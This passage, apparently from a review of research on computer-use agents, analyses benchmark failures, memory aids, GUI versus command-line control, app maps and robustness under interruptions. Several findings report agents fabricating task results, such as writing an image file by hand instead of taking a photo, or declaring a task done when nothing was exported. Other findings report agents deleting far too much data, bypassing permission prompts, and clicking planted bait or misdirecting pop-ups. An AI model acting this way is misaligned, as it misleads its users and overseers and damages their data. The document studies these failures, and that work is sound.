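- In hidden operation blindness, the task needs a hidden operation and the agent doesn't find it. One agent that had to create a folder pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the browser's bookmarks bar.
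- In a grounding error, it picks the right visible target but clicks in the wrong place.

The agent attempted 316 OSWorld tasks. A second AI model read the records of the failed runs and gave each run every label that applied, so the published percentages add up to more than 100%. They are shares of all 316 tasks, including the ones the agent completed.

Hidden operation blindness occurred in 67.1% of the OSWorld tasks. The agent's success rate was only 18.3%, so that is about four in five of its failed runs. On WebForge, a set of browser tasks, it occurred in only four of 50 tasks (8.0%), but the agent still did worse overall, completing just one. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to interface design, because web pages usually show their controls directly, while desktop programs keep many of theirs in menus, right-click menus and keyboard shortcuts. The most common failure on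 WebForge was grounding, at 70.0%, which they put down to the many small click targets on a web page.

These rates describe a weak agent. Claude Fable 5's 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified leaves only about 15% of tasks for failures of every type combined.

### Remembering where a command was

One remedy is to show the agent how someone reached the command before. Choi and colleagues built a memory from AgentNet, a collection of recorded computer sessions. At each step, the harness looked up similar moments in those sessions and added their full screenshots to the model's input. Success rose slightly, but hidden operation blindness rose from 67.1% to 78.8%.

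| Memory | Success rate | Cognitive | Visual state | Hidden operation | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Full action-centred system | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

The researchers' explanation is that a full screenshot helps the agent work out where it is in the task but also adds a lot of irrelevant detail. The sidebar icon in Impress takes up a tiny part of the window, and the agent has to pick it out from everything else on the screen. In the dissolve task, the agent with full screenshots chose the right icon but got the coordinates wrong and missed it.

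Their alternative stores only the part of the screen that an action affected. The harness compares screenshots from before and after a recorded action and draws a box around the pixels that changed. It enlarges the box to the smallest panel, dialog or window that contains it. The memory stores this crop with the action and a short description of what the person was doing. When the agent later faces a similar subtask, it receives the five closest examples. For the dissolve task, a crop of the sidebar was enough for the agent to click the right icon.

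The full system also limits its search to recorded sessions that match the current task, and checks each proposed action for signs that the agent has already gone wrong. If it finds any, it retrieves examples of corrections.

The 33.3% improvement over full screenshots that Choi and colleagues report is relative. The share of tasks completed rose from 20.4% to 27.2%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. The gain over no memory was 8.9 points. Cropping alone accounts for 5.4 of the 6.8 points, and the remaining 1.4 amount to about four tasks, which could easily be chance. On WebForge, the agent completed 2.0% of tasks whether it used no memory, full screenshots or the full system.

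Hidden operation blindness accounts for roughly 82% of failed tasks with no memory, 99% with full screenshots, 81% with crops and 72% with the full system. Compared with no memory, cropping therefore reduced the number of failures but barely changed the share involving hidden operations. The 99% is suspicious because the labeling model may have applied the label too freely, so some of the apparent harm from full screenshots may come from the labeling.

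### Professional software

Engineering and design programs have some of the deepest menus of all. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on 436 tasks in 13 such programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and the mapping program ArcGIS, and sorts the tasks into levels:

| Level | Example | Tasks | Average for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One operation | Adjust an image's brightness in Photoshop | 252 | 5.1 steps, 15 seconds |
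| 2. A complete task in one program | Draw a badminton court in AutoCAD | 164 | 20.4 steps, 83 seconds |
| 3. Several programs | Total the population by street in ArcGIS, then analyze it in Excel | 10 | 86.9 steps, 8 minutes |
| 4. Creative work | Design a logo for a children's dentist | 10 | not given |
| 5. A whole project | Weeks of work across departments | none yet | not given |

The best agent, Claude 4 Sonnet with its own computer-use tools, completed 45.9% of level 1 tasks and 24.4% of level 2 tasks. No agent completed any of the ten level 3 tasks, though with so few tasks the true success rate could be as high as about 26%.

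Adding steps lowers success, but these results suggest that multiplying the risk of each step can badly exaggerate the drop. A level 2 task takes a person four times as many steps as a level 1 task. If every step carried the same independent risk, Claude's 45.9% success rate at level 1 would fall to about 4% at level 2 (0.459⁴), but it achieved 24.4%. One likely reason is that errors are concentrated in particular programs. Claude completed 53.2% of the level 2 business tasks, where the main program is R, a statistics package that accepts written scripts, but only 9% to 19% in the other five fields.

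The researchers also compared three ways of showing the screen to a model: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with the accessibility tree, and a screenshot with a labeled box that the harness draws around each control (Set-of-Marks). The table gives success at level 1, then level 2.

| Model | Screenshot | With accessibility tree | With marked controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.9%, 8.6% | 45.1%, 13.5% | 36.4%, 19.1% |
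| o3 | 20.3%, 6.2% | 34.6%, 7.7% | 24.2%, 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.1%, 1.9% | 18.2%, 1.9% | 9.9%, 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.2%, 1.9% | 16.9%, 4.3% | 10.7%, 4.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.1%, 0.6% | 5.9%, 0.6% | 6.2%, 2.5% |

*ProSoftArena* concludes that neither the accessibility tree nor marks are better overall. The tree works better where controls are tiny and crowded, because the boxes drawn as marks cover neighboring buttons. It also lets the agent click controls that the harness can't mark because the program doesn't report their position. Marks work better for toolbars full of icons without text. The tree may list such an icon only as a button, while a mark lets the model look at the picture and choose its label in one step. The tree did best at level 1 for four of the five models, and marks did best at level 2 for all five.

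Giving an agent every input at once can lower its success rate. Qwen2.5-VL completed 21.1% of level 1 tasks in the drawing program Illustrator when given marks and a plain screenshot, but only 5.3% when also given the full accessibility tree. Those figures probably represent four tasks and one task out of 19, so they are only weak evidence.

A review of 150 failed runs found that agents often couldn't locate a feature in the interface or confused what two controls do. Planning mistakes and missed clicks were also common, but the researchers don't report how often each type of failure occurred. An agent that can't find a feature could ask a person for help. In a code editor, GPT-5 completed 26.7% of level 2 tasks alone and 73.3% when an expert could take over, which took the expert about 48 seconds per task. When GPT-5 had to request help itself, it did so only about once in every three tasks,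 and its success rate was 33.3%.

### Avoiding the menus

Many commands have a shortcut that skips the menus. Choi and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to play a video stream in the media player VLC. It reached the right dialog through the menus, but misclicked the Play button and assumed that it had finished. With the full memory system, it pressed Ctrl+N, which opens the dialog directly, and succeeded. But shortcuts are hidden too, so the agent has to know them, and the wrong one can do something else, as Ctrl+Shift+B did. Some programs also have a search box for commands, which is safer because it shows matching names before the agent runs one.

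Phone apps have deep links, internal addresses that open a particular screen. *From Tapping to Hopping* (2026) reports on agents trained to use them. Even in tests without deep links, these agents did better than ones trained only to tap and swipe, at all three model sizes. In one example, the task required an email address from a résumé. The agent trained with deep links went straight back to the document and had the address in two steps, while the agent trained only to tap and swipe searched the mail and contacts apps first and took 21.

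A more drastic option is for the agent to bypass the graphical interface and give the application written commands. Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to judge whether this works better than clicking, because they test each kind of agent on different tasks.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that work through the screen with agents that use a command-line interface (CLI). Both kinds were given the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and the same checks on the result. The screen agents could click, drag, scroll and type, but couldn't open a terminal or run a script. The CLI agents had a set of commands for each application, from a project called CLI-Anything, and weren't allowed to edit the files directly.

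| Model | Clicking | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, with repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

Each of the three models tested with both clicking and commands did about twice as well by clicking. Commands were faster, though. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task using commands, while GPT-5.4 took between seven and eight minutes by clicking.

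The last row explains much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of what the checks looked for. For example, an agent can't add a chapter label in the sound editor Audacity if no command creates labels. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the command sets until every check was achievable, and success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is an upper limit for these tasks, because the repairs relied on knowing what the checks would look for, which a company writing commands for its own software wouldn't know. Even after the repairs, agents using commands succeeded much less often than agents that clicked, both on spreadsheet tasks (41.7% versus 61.1%) and on web tasks (35.3% versus 88.2%).

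The researchers also examined 80 failed runs of each kind. Gaps or faults in the command set caused 93.8% of the command failures. In one, the agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, but there was no command for this. It chose a configuration field with a plausible name, but the setting was stored under a different name. In the clicking runs, 38.7% of failures came from not finding the right control, and 61.3% from carrying out the procedure badly, such as skipping a confirmation or doing steps in the wrong order. One agent created all the labels it was asked for, went through an export dialog and declared the task done, but the export had produced no file.

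Zhou and colleagues tested whether telling an agent where to click helps, by adding instructions such as "Use Tracks > Add New > Mono Track" to the descriptions of 176 tasks. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one extra task, and its average time fell by a fifth, from 397 to 315 seconds. If failure to find controls also caused 38.7% of the failures in these tasks, fixing all of those failures would have raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points.

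This is the strongest evidence that deep menus are not the main obstacle for a capable model. The agent apparently found most of the routes anyway, only more slowly, and where it failed, a written route wasn't enough to make the run succeed. It also shows why the 67.1% from GPT-5.4-mini needs careful reading. A run that misses a hidden operation can have three other labels as well, and fixing one problem leaves the others.

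### Phone agents that never see the screen

On Android phones, an agent can use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives direct access to files, settings and databases through typed commands. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used only this tool with agents that used only the screen. The best agent using commands, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 51.9% in MobileWorld, a harder test in which more of the tasks span several apps. The best screen agent that the researchers could run themselves, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3% and 43.2%.

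The two groups use different models as well as different interfaces, though the researchers describe the interface as the only difference. Claude Opus 4.7 is one of Anthropic's large commercial models, and GUI-Owl is an open model with 32 billion parameters. When Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same, clicking did better. The phone comparison shows that a strong model can do well without the screen, but not that the same model would do worse with it.

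Gu and colleagues also wrote 45 kinds of task that suit commands, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or listing the apps with permission to see the phone's location. Command agents completed 61% to 69% of these, and screen agents completed 22% to 33%. The selection favors commands, but the tasks are ordinary requests, and doing them by hand requires opening the same menu repeatedly.

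In the largest group of screen-agent failures, 27.3% of those classified, the agent repeated the same action for 30 to 50 steps in a row, with the same reasoning each time, while the screen stayed unchanged. A simple check in the harness could stop the run, or at least warn the model, after a few identical actions on an unchanged screen.

Another 4.1% came from a single hidden operation. Renaming a file in the notes app Markor requires a long press on the file's name in the file list. The agents instead opened the file and cycled through the editor's menus, which looked like the natural place for the command. In a further 2.4%, agents tapped or scrolled in other places that needed a long press. Nothing on the screen shows that a long press will do anything, so reading the labels more carefully wouldn't have helped.

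Commands introduced their own errors. The most common, at 20.7% of the classified command failures, was writing to the wrong database. For example, an agent added text messages to Android's standard message store when the app kept its messages elsewhere. In 7.6%, the agent sent an app an instruction and assumed the app had carried it out. In 8.2%, it fabricated the result, for instance by writing an image file by hand when the task was to take a photo. A few runs (0.8%) deleted far too much, such as all of an app's data when the task was to remove one entry. On somebody's own phone, these would be the most serious errors. Commands also read private data without the permission prompts that normally protect it.

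Some tasks have no command. Working with human reviewers, the researchers found command solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most of the remaining tasks involve reading a photographed receipt, drawing freehand, or using the camera or microphone. A few need information that appears only on an app's screen, such as the total in a shopping cart.

An agent that can both click and run commands should probably use a command when a documented one exists and the result can be checked in the application. Otherwise, it should probably use the screen. *CUA-Universe* (2026) describes training environments in which each application accepts both clicks and commands, so that agents can practice the separate skill of deciding when to switch.

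### Mapping an application in advance

Several research groups have a program explore an application first and store a map of it, so that an agent doesn't have to rediscover the menus each time it uses the application. Each point on the map is a screen, and each link is an action that leads from one to another.

Chai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *UI-KOBE*, built maps of phone apps by having AI models try 300 actions in each. After every action, the model checks whether it has seen the resulting screen before and records the link between screens. It treats two pages of search results as the same screen even if the results differ. The average map had 54 screens and 226 links and cost $6.20 to make. The researchers give the time as 3.2 hours in one place and 6.4 in another. During a task, the agent finds its current screen on the map and chooses from a list of known actions, or proposes its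 own if none fits.

| Model | AndroidWorld, alone | AndroidWorld, with map | A3, alone | A3, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 70.7% | 26% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.8% | 72.4% | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 66.8% | 77.6% | 52% | 78% |

A3 is a test on online apps whose content changes. On both tests, the smallest model with a map did better than the largest model without one. However, the agents with maps also had a memory for task progress and a separate planning step. Chai and colleagues didn't test these additions without the map, so some of the improvement may come from them.

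Orsini and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, measuring only whether the agent reached the right screen, such as the page for creating an alarm, and not what it did there. Two models attempted 84 tasks in six apps under four conditions: no map, a map from random exploration, a map from systematic exploration, and a handmade map.

| Map | UI-TARS | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 59.5% |
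| Random exploration | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Systematic exploration | 58.3% | 71.4% |
| Made by hand | 70.2% | 66.7% |

Every map raised the success rate, but only one of the six gains was statistically significant, the one for UI-TARS with the handmade map. The maps also ranked differently for the two models. With 84 tasks, the experiment is too small to show which kind of exploration is best.

The results give some idea of what a useful map needs. The systematic maps contained the right destination for only 55 of the 84 tasks. The handmade maps had cleaner routes but covered fewer screens, which may be why they didn't help Qwen-VL-Max more. That model did best, at 79.8%, with automatically chosen destinations and handmade routes. Of 48 failures with a map, 22 came from looking up the wrong destination and 15 from stopping at a neighboring screen. Supplying the correct destinations by hand while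 keeping the automatic routes didn't help (70.2% compared with 71.4%), so better lookup may do little without better routes.

A map can also be wrong or incomplete. Chai and colleagues found links that recorded the intended action when the explorer had clicked something nearby, so an agent that trusts such a link will end up on the wrong screen. They also found gaps that 300 actions of exploration hadn't filled. In one of these gaps, the smallest model guessed wrong and got lost, while the two larger ones found their way back to a screen on the map. Advertisements and changing content make mapping harder. The explorer in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) skips anything it identifies as an advertisement. After each action it tries to return to the previous screen, and if it lands somewhere unexpected, it records that as a new link.

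Maps also go out of date. Chai et al. and Orsini et al. both warn that the software must be explored again after a large redesign, so anyone who relies on a map should rebuild it for each release and compare the agent's success with and without it. The exploring should happen on a test account, because a program that tries every control it hasn't pressed before will eventually press "Delete" or "Buy now". Orsini et al. used separate devices and disposable accounts throughout.

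## Testing with interruptions and unusual starting states

An agent that can navigate every menu in a presentation program may still fail when the program opens with a prompt to recover yesterday's document. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because every run starts from the same prepared state and few unexpected events occur. To find out how an agent copes, testers have to introduce such disruptions deliberately and measure how much its performance drops.

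### Pairing clean runs with disturbed ones

In the basic design, the tester runs the same task on a clean system and on one that differs only by a single disturbance, such as the recovery dialog. Both conditions need several runs per task, because agents also fail by chance on a clean system.

Researchers often summarize the comparison as relative degradation, which is the fall in success rate divided by the success rate in clean conditions. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that solved 85.6% of web tasks in clean conditions and 71.4% in disturbed ones. That drop of 14.2 percentage points is a relative degradation of 16.6% (14.2 ÷ 85.6). This measure makes strong and weak agents easier to compare, but it exaggerates small changes in very weak ones. An agent that falls from 4% to 2% has a relative degradation of 50% after losing two tasks in a hundred, so a report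 should also give both success rates.

To confirm that the disturbed task is still possible, someone should complete it by hand, using only the actions available to the agent and staying within the same step limit. Some disturbances, however, can't be resolved through the interface. If a login page asks for a password the agent wasn't given, it should stop and ask, and the tester should score that as correct.

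A dialog set to appear after 30 seconds will interrupt one agent in the middle of the task and appear after another has finished. A better trigger is a change on the screen, such as the gallery of transitions opening, because every agent then sees the dialog at roughly the same point in the task.

A good agent will take extra steps to deal with the dialog, so the success check should look at the saved presentation rather than compare the agent's actions with a recorded solution. The check should not rely on the agent's own report either, partly because disturbances made agents worse at judging whether they had succeeded in *StressWeb* (2026), a test of web agents on deliberately disturbed sites.

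### Tests on recorded screens

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this kind, used recorded screenshots instead of running software. The researchers collected 5,318 tasks by recording people at work on 392 websites and desktop programs. Of these tasks, 200 include anomalies, which fall into seven types: a click that does nothing, an unexpected login page, a captcha, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a page that keeps loading, and a lost connection. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and gives the next action and its position. Besides clicking and typing, it can wait or call a person.

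UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of the ordinary tasks and 4.7% of the abnormal ones. CogAgent, another model trained to use interfaces, completed 14.4% and 2.1%. The three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, completed no abnormal tasks. But the ordinary and abnormal tasks were different tasks, so these figures don't show how much the anomalies lowered completion rates. The scoring was also strict, since a task counted as complete only if every action and position matched the one recorded solution.

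The scores for single steps are more informative. In the abnormal tasks, GPT-4o chose the right action 55% of the time but the right position only 2% of the time, while UI-TARS scored 29% for actions and 62% for positions. GPT-4o often recognized the needed action but couldn't locate where to perform it, whereas UI-TARS clicked accurately but often on the wrong thing. When a login page appeared on the website 58.com, UI-TARS chose to click "58.com" again, which would have caused an endless loop on the live site.

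A benchmark built from recordings can't show that loop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *D-GARA*, point out that it supplies the correct next screenshot even after a wrong answer, so mistakes have no consequences. An agent that mishandles a recorded pop-up still moves on to the next screen.

### Interrupting a running app

Chen and colleagues' own test interrupts agents while they use real Android apps. It has 152 tasks in eight apps, including the shopping app JD.com and the map app Amap. Before each action, the test software reads the text list of elements on the screen and checks it against a set of rules. One rule for Amap applies when at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" are present. The software then shows a dialog asking for permission to use the phone's location.

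If the agent accepts, the software opens the phone's settings, where the agent has to enable the permission and then navigate back. If it refuses, the app closes. The rules are in separate configuration files, so a tester can add an interruption without changing the rest of the software.

After every action, the software also checks the screen for signs that the task is complete, such as a video's button marked "Liked". The agent can take detours without penalty, but it fails if it declares the task done too early. People review the automatic verdicts. The automatic check passes an agent that reaches the right screen without recognizing it, and it can miss hidden state, such as a change the app displays but hasn't saved.

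The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks out of 152.

| Model | Solved when clean | Solved when interrupted | Relative degradation | Solved only when clean | Solved only when interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 15% | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 12% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 33% | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 22% | 40 | 23 |
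| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55% | 55 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize another measure, the share of tasks an agent solves without interruptions that it also solves with them. This is 66.7% for GPT-4o, which failed 35 tasks when interrupted that it solved otherwise. It also solved 22 tasks only when interrupted, and a low-battery warning is unlikely to have helped. GPT-4o probably solves these 22 tasks on some runs and not on others. The same variation would explain many of the 35 failures, so the measure probably overstates the harm interruptions do.

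For GPT-4o, McNemar's test, which compares the losses with the gains, gives (35 − 22)² ÷ 57, or about 3.0. That is below the threshold of 3.84, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that interruptions hurt the model. The other four models pass the threshold, UI-TARS narrowly with 4.6 and AgentCPM easily with 41.7. A second set of clean runs would have made these results easier to judge, because it would show how many clean successes an agent repeats when nothing goes wrong.

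The mix of interruptions also affects the totals. Network problems account for 65 of the 152 tasks, low battery or overheating for 43, and crashes and permission requests for only 14 each. Most of the interruptions are dialogs built from templates, so many of the "network" tasks probably test whether an agent can deal with a notice about the connection rather than work offline.

Agents were much better at dismissing interruptions than at working through them. When a dialog offered "Install Now" and "Close", they usually chose "Close" and continued their task. The researchers then removed "Close", so agents had to complete the installation before returning to the task. Of the tasks it had completed without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL completed 96.2% when both buttons were available and 41.3% when only "Install Now" was. AgentCPM fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. Qwen's percentages match 25 of 26 tasks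 and 26 of 63, so the two groups probably contain different tasks, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Tests should include dialogs that the agent can't simply close.

An agent can return to the right screen after a crash without recovering the work it had done there. After an app crashed, GPT-4o reopened it, returned to the search page and pressed the search button. It had typed the search term before the crash, and its history still recorded that step, but the search box now held a suggested term, so the agent searched for the wrong thing. This would have counted as a recovery in a test that ended once the app was running again.

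### RealGUINoise: 42 disturbances on websites and phones

Wu and colleagues apply the paired design to 207 tasks, of which 172 use copies of websites such as Amazon and the BBC and 35 use five open-source Android apps. They serve the web pages from their own machine and add disturbances by editing the page code or the apps' source code. Their 42 types of disturbance fall into four categories.

| Category | What it changes | Relative degradation |
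|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information or controls become available | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the content appears to mean | 26.7% |
| Behavioral | How controls respond | 23.1% |
| Visual | How the screen looks | 16.0% |

Five web agents and two phone agents attempted each task three times in clean conditions and three times with the disturbance. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so these results are better evidence about recent models than the Android results are. The main measure is pass@3.

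Every agent did worse when disturbed, with relative drops in success rate ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent. Self-Operating Computer remained the most successful agent on the web, though it fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, while WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents both started at 40.0%, but Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7% and AppAgent to 8.6%.

The phone percentages are based on only 35 tasks. AppAgent's successes fell from 14 to 3, and Mobile-Agent-E's from 14 to 9. AppAgent's drop is too large to be chance, even if all three of its successes were on tasks it had failed before. Mobile-Agent-E's drop is less certain, because even if it lost five tasks and gained none, chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction about one time in sixteen.

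The evidence on single disturbances is weaker still. The 35 phone tasks are spread over seven phone disturbances, so each disturbance was tested on about five tasks, of which an agent would typically solve two in clean conditions. Some disturbances, such as a grayscale blur, had almost no effect. With an incoming call, a notification at the top of the phone's screen, or a web page embedded inside another, agents failed every task they had solved in clean conditions. The call and the notification also count as temporal disturbances, so they may have raised the figure for that category. Delayed loading belongs to the same category but is a different problem, because the agent acts on a screen that is about to change.

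Pass@3 probably understates how much disturbances harm anyone who runs an agent only once. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of clean runs and 40% of disturbed ones, with the same chances on every task. Its single-run success rate falls by 43% in relative terms. Its pass@3 falls by only 19%, from 97% to 78%, because it has three chances to get past the disturbance. Its all-pass@3 falls by 81%, from 34% to 6%.

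Wu and colleagues stopped every run after ten steps, counting each cycle of the agent's loop as one step. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within that limit, but dealing with a disturbance leaves an agent fewer steps for the task itself. In one shopping task, an agent clicked a misleading banner, landed on the wrong page and tried searching the page's source code for "white dress". It eventually returned to the shop's search box but ran out of steps. A longer limit would show how many of the failed runs could have succeeded with more steps.

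GPT-5.5 also judged whether each run had succeeded, using a written description of the correct outcome. On a sample of runs, it agreed with human judges 94.4% of the time on task completion and 97.2% on safety. This is good agreement, but the percentages match 34 and 35 runs out of 36, so the sample seems small. The judge was also the same model used in six of the seven agents. Checking the final state directly, where the software allows it, would avoid both problems.

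Under visual disturbances, the three agents that click on screen coordinates had relative degradation of 6.6% to 12.5%, compared with 20.0% to 62.5% for the three that pick an element from a list or a labeled screen. Clicking on coordinates could well be more robust to changes in appearance, but the agents also differ in how they plan, what they see and how they carry out actions, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The two phone figures, 12.5% and 62.5%, imply that each agent solved just eight of these tasks in clean conditions, with Mobile-Agent-E losing one and AppAgent five. Wu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory and don't claim that design caused it.

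### When a different path is a good sign

Two runs can end with the same result and have little else in common. Wu and colleagues measure this with the action difference rate, which they adapted from a measure of errors in speech recognition. They line up the clean run with the disturbed one, treating each step as a combination of the screen before, the action and the screen after. They then count the steps that the disturbed run replaced, left out or added, and divide by the number of steps in the clean run:

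(replaced + left out + added) ÷ steps in the clean run

Suppose an agent normally adds the dissolve transition in five steps. In the disturbed run, it closes the recovery dialog, opens the wrong menu, backs out and then takes the usual five steps. It has added three steps, so the difference is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Another agent takes the first two of the five steps and gives up. It has left out three, so its difference is also 0.6.

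The measure therefore can't distinguish recovery from failure unless the task's result is also known. An agent that does nothing scores exactly 1, while one that keeps trying can score higher. Self-Operating Computer had the largest average difference, 1.34, and the highest success rate under disturbance. AppAgent had the smallest difference, 0.79, and the lowest success rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept finding its place and revising its actions, while AppAgent may have stopped early.

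Among pairs in which both runs succeeded, the average difference was still 0.81. It was 1.60 for pop-ups with a small close button and 0.24 for shadows behind the text. Visual disturbances had the largest average difference of the four categories, 1.15, but reduced the number of successes least, so agents apparently worked around many of them. These detours matter to users who pay per step or have to wait for the result.

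Some of that 0.81 would occur without any disturbance, because agents often solve the same task in different ways. Comparing pairs of undisturbed runs would show how much. Without that baseline, a tester can rank disturbances by how far they divert an agent but can't say how much of the difference each one caused.

### Safety under disturbance

An interruption can also lead an agent to do something harmful. For each task, Wu and colleagues list unsafe actions and consequences, and a run counts as safe only if it contains none of them. The share of safe runs fell from 98.6% in clean conditions to 78.6% in disturbed ones for Claude Computer Use, from 100% to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E, and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. The smallest relative fall among the web agents was 3.2%.

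Part of this fall comes from the way the test works. Some disturbances include bait, such as a misleading banner, and an agent that takes it may land on a page reading "You are hijacked!", which counts as unsafe. The clean version of the site presumably has no such trap, so a near-perfect score there is partly guaranteed. The result shows that agents often fall for deceptive elements that ordinary web pages do contain, but not that a slow page or an unusual font makes them act unsafely.

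The bait also makes it harder to distinguish an accident from an attack. In one search task, an agent typed its query into a search box that the researchers had added. When nothing happened, it clicked the box's icon, which hijacked the page. The agent went back but never found the answer. A company worried about accidental interruptions should report such traps separately from phone calls and loading delays.

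Claude's larger fall doesn't establish that its model is less safe than GPT-5.5, because Claude Computer Use also has its own software for controlling the computer, and the experiment didn't vary the model and software separately. The score also treats a harmless wrong page and a serious mistake alike, and an agent that stops immediately will look perfectly safe. The most useful single figure for a buyer would be the share of runs that were both successful and safe.

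### Disturbances on the desktop

Pop-ups, login checks and changes of screen resolution reduced agents' performance the most in *AgentHijack* (2026), a desktop test. Sun, Zhu and colleagues applied each of nine disturbances to all 369 OSWorld tasks, making 3,321 disturbed tasks, and the agents worked from screenshots. The strongest existing agent they tested was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the last column shows their improved version of it.

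| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Relative degradation | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | none | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 58% | 21.5% |
| Login verification | 10.5% | 57% | 20.2% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 52% | 12.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 20% | 21.2% |
| App minimized | 20.8% | 14% | 24.5% |
| Network error | 22.0% | 9% | 23.1% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 7% | 24.4% |
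| Subtitles over the screen | 22.8% | 6% | 26.5% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 4% | 27.3% |

Sun and colleagues report that UI-TARS averages 18.7% under disturbance, but that average includes the clean condition. The average over the nine disturbances alone is 18.1%, a relative drop of 25% from the clean condition. Excluding the clean condition also lowers the improved version's average from 22.9% to 22.3%.

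These results seem to contradict *RealGUINoise*, where visual disturbances were the least harmful, because the two tests define their categories differently. Sun and colleagues classify pop-ups and changed resolution as visual. Marks and subtitles, which only decorate the screen, had little effect, as did grayscale blur on the web. But a pop-up may require a response, and a new resolution moves every target. Similarly, the most harmful disturbances in *StressWeb* changed the rules of interaction. A tester with little time should therefore start with disturbances that change what the agent has to do.

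The example pop-up in *AgentHijack* reads "Please click: (1480, 361)", which looks more like an attempt to misdirect the agent than a message from a chat program. The 58% figure may therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary notification.

In the recorded runs, the agent clicked on pop-ups even when they weren't covering the button it needed. When an accidental click opened a Help menu while it was creating a file, it turned its attention to the menu. It also mistook changes it hadn't caused for the results of its own actions. It kept trying when there was no network or when a login page required a password it didn't know.

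In that last case, the task may have been impossible. If the agent has no password, a low success rate under login verification is weak evidence that it lacks skill. In the improved version, the same model also acts as an "onlooker", which checks the starting screen against a list of known errors and can ask for the environment to be set up again. If the test then resets the environment, the disturbance disappears, which would help explain the rise from 10.5% to 20.2%. The onlooker also describes what changed on the screen after each action, so that the agent is less likely to mistake an outside event for the result of its own action.

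The researchers trained the improved version on 128 tasks sampled from the same benchmark, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with the tasks. Its success rate without disturbances also rose by 3.6 points. With disturbances, it lost about 20% of that rate, while the original lost 25% of its own, so the gain in robustness is smaller than the gain in success.

The low scores limit what we can learn from the test about current agents. GPT-4o solved only 5.4% of the clean tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.2%, so their scores had little room to fall. The paper gives the step limit as 15 in one place and 10 in another, and either is short for OSWorld tasks that typically take an agent about 30 steps. Repeating the test with an agent that now solves most OSWorld tasks would be much more informative, because its score would have far more room to fall.

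### Starting from the middle of a task

Even without interruptions, an agent may start with the software in an unusual state. A user may have opened a menu, completed half the work or left the program on an unrelated page before asking for help. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 altered starting states for 111 tasks in ten desktop and web applications. Short scripts create these states by carrying out a few actions before the agent takes over, and the researchers checked by hand that every task was still solvable.

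Even a menu that is already open at the start can disrupt an agent's plan. If the first step is to click the menu and the agent doesn't notice that it is open, the click closes it, and every later step depends on a menu that is no longer there.

The published results are broken down by application. Adding them up gives these totals, which come from a 2026 revision of the paper:

| Who did the tasks | Usual start | Altered start | Relative degradation |
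|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 91.9% | 83.8% | 9% |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39% |
| Agent S2 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 29% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 58% |

People also did slightly worse from the altered starts, so some of the agents' losses reflect harder tasks. The remaining loss is large and comes from changes that most users would barely notice. The human results are a useful addition to the paired design because they help distinguish the effect of harder tasks from the agents' trouble with the altered starts.

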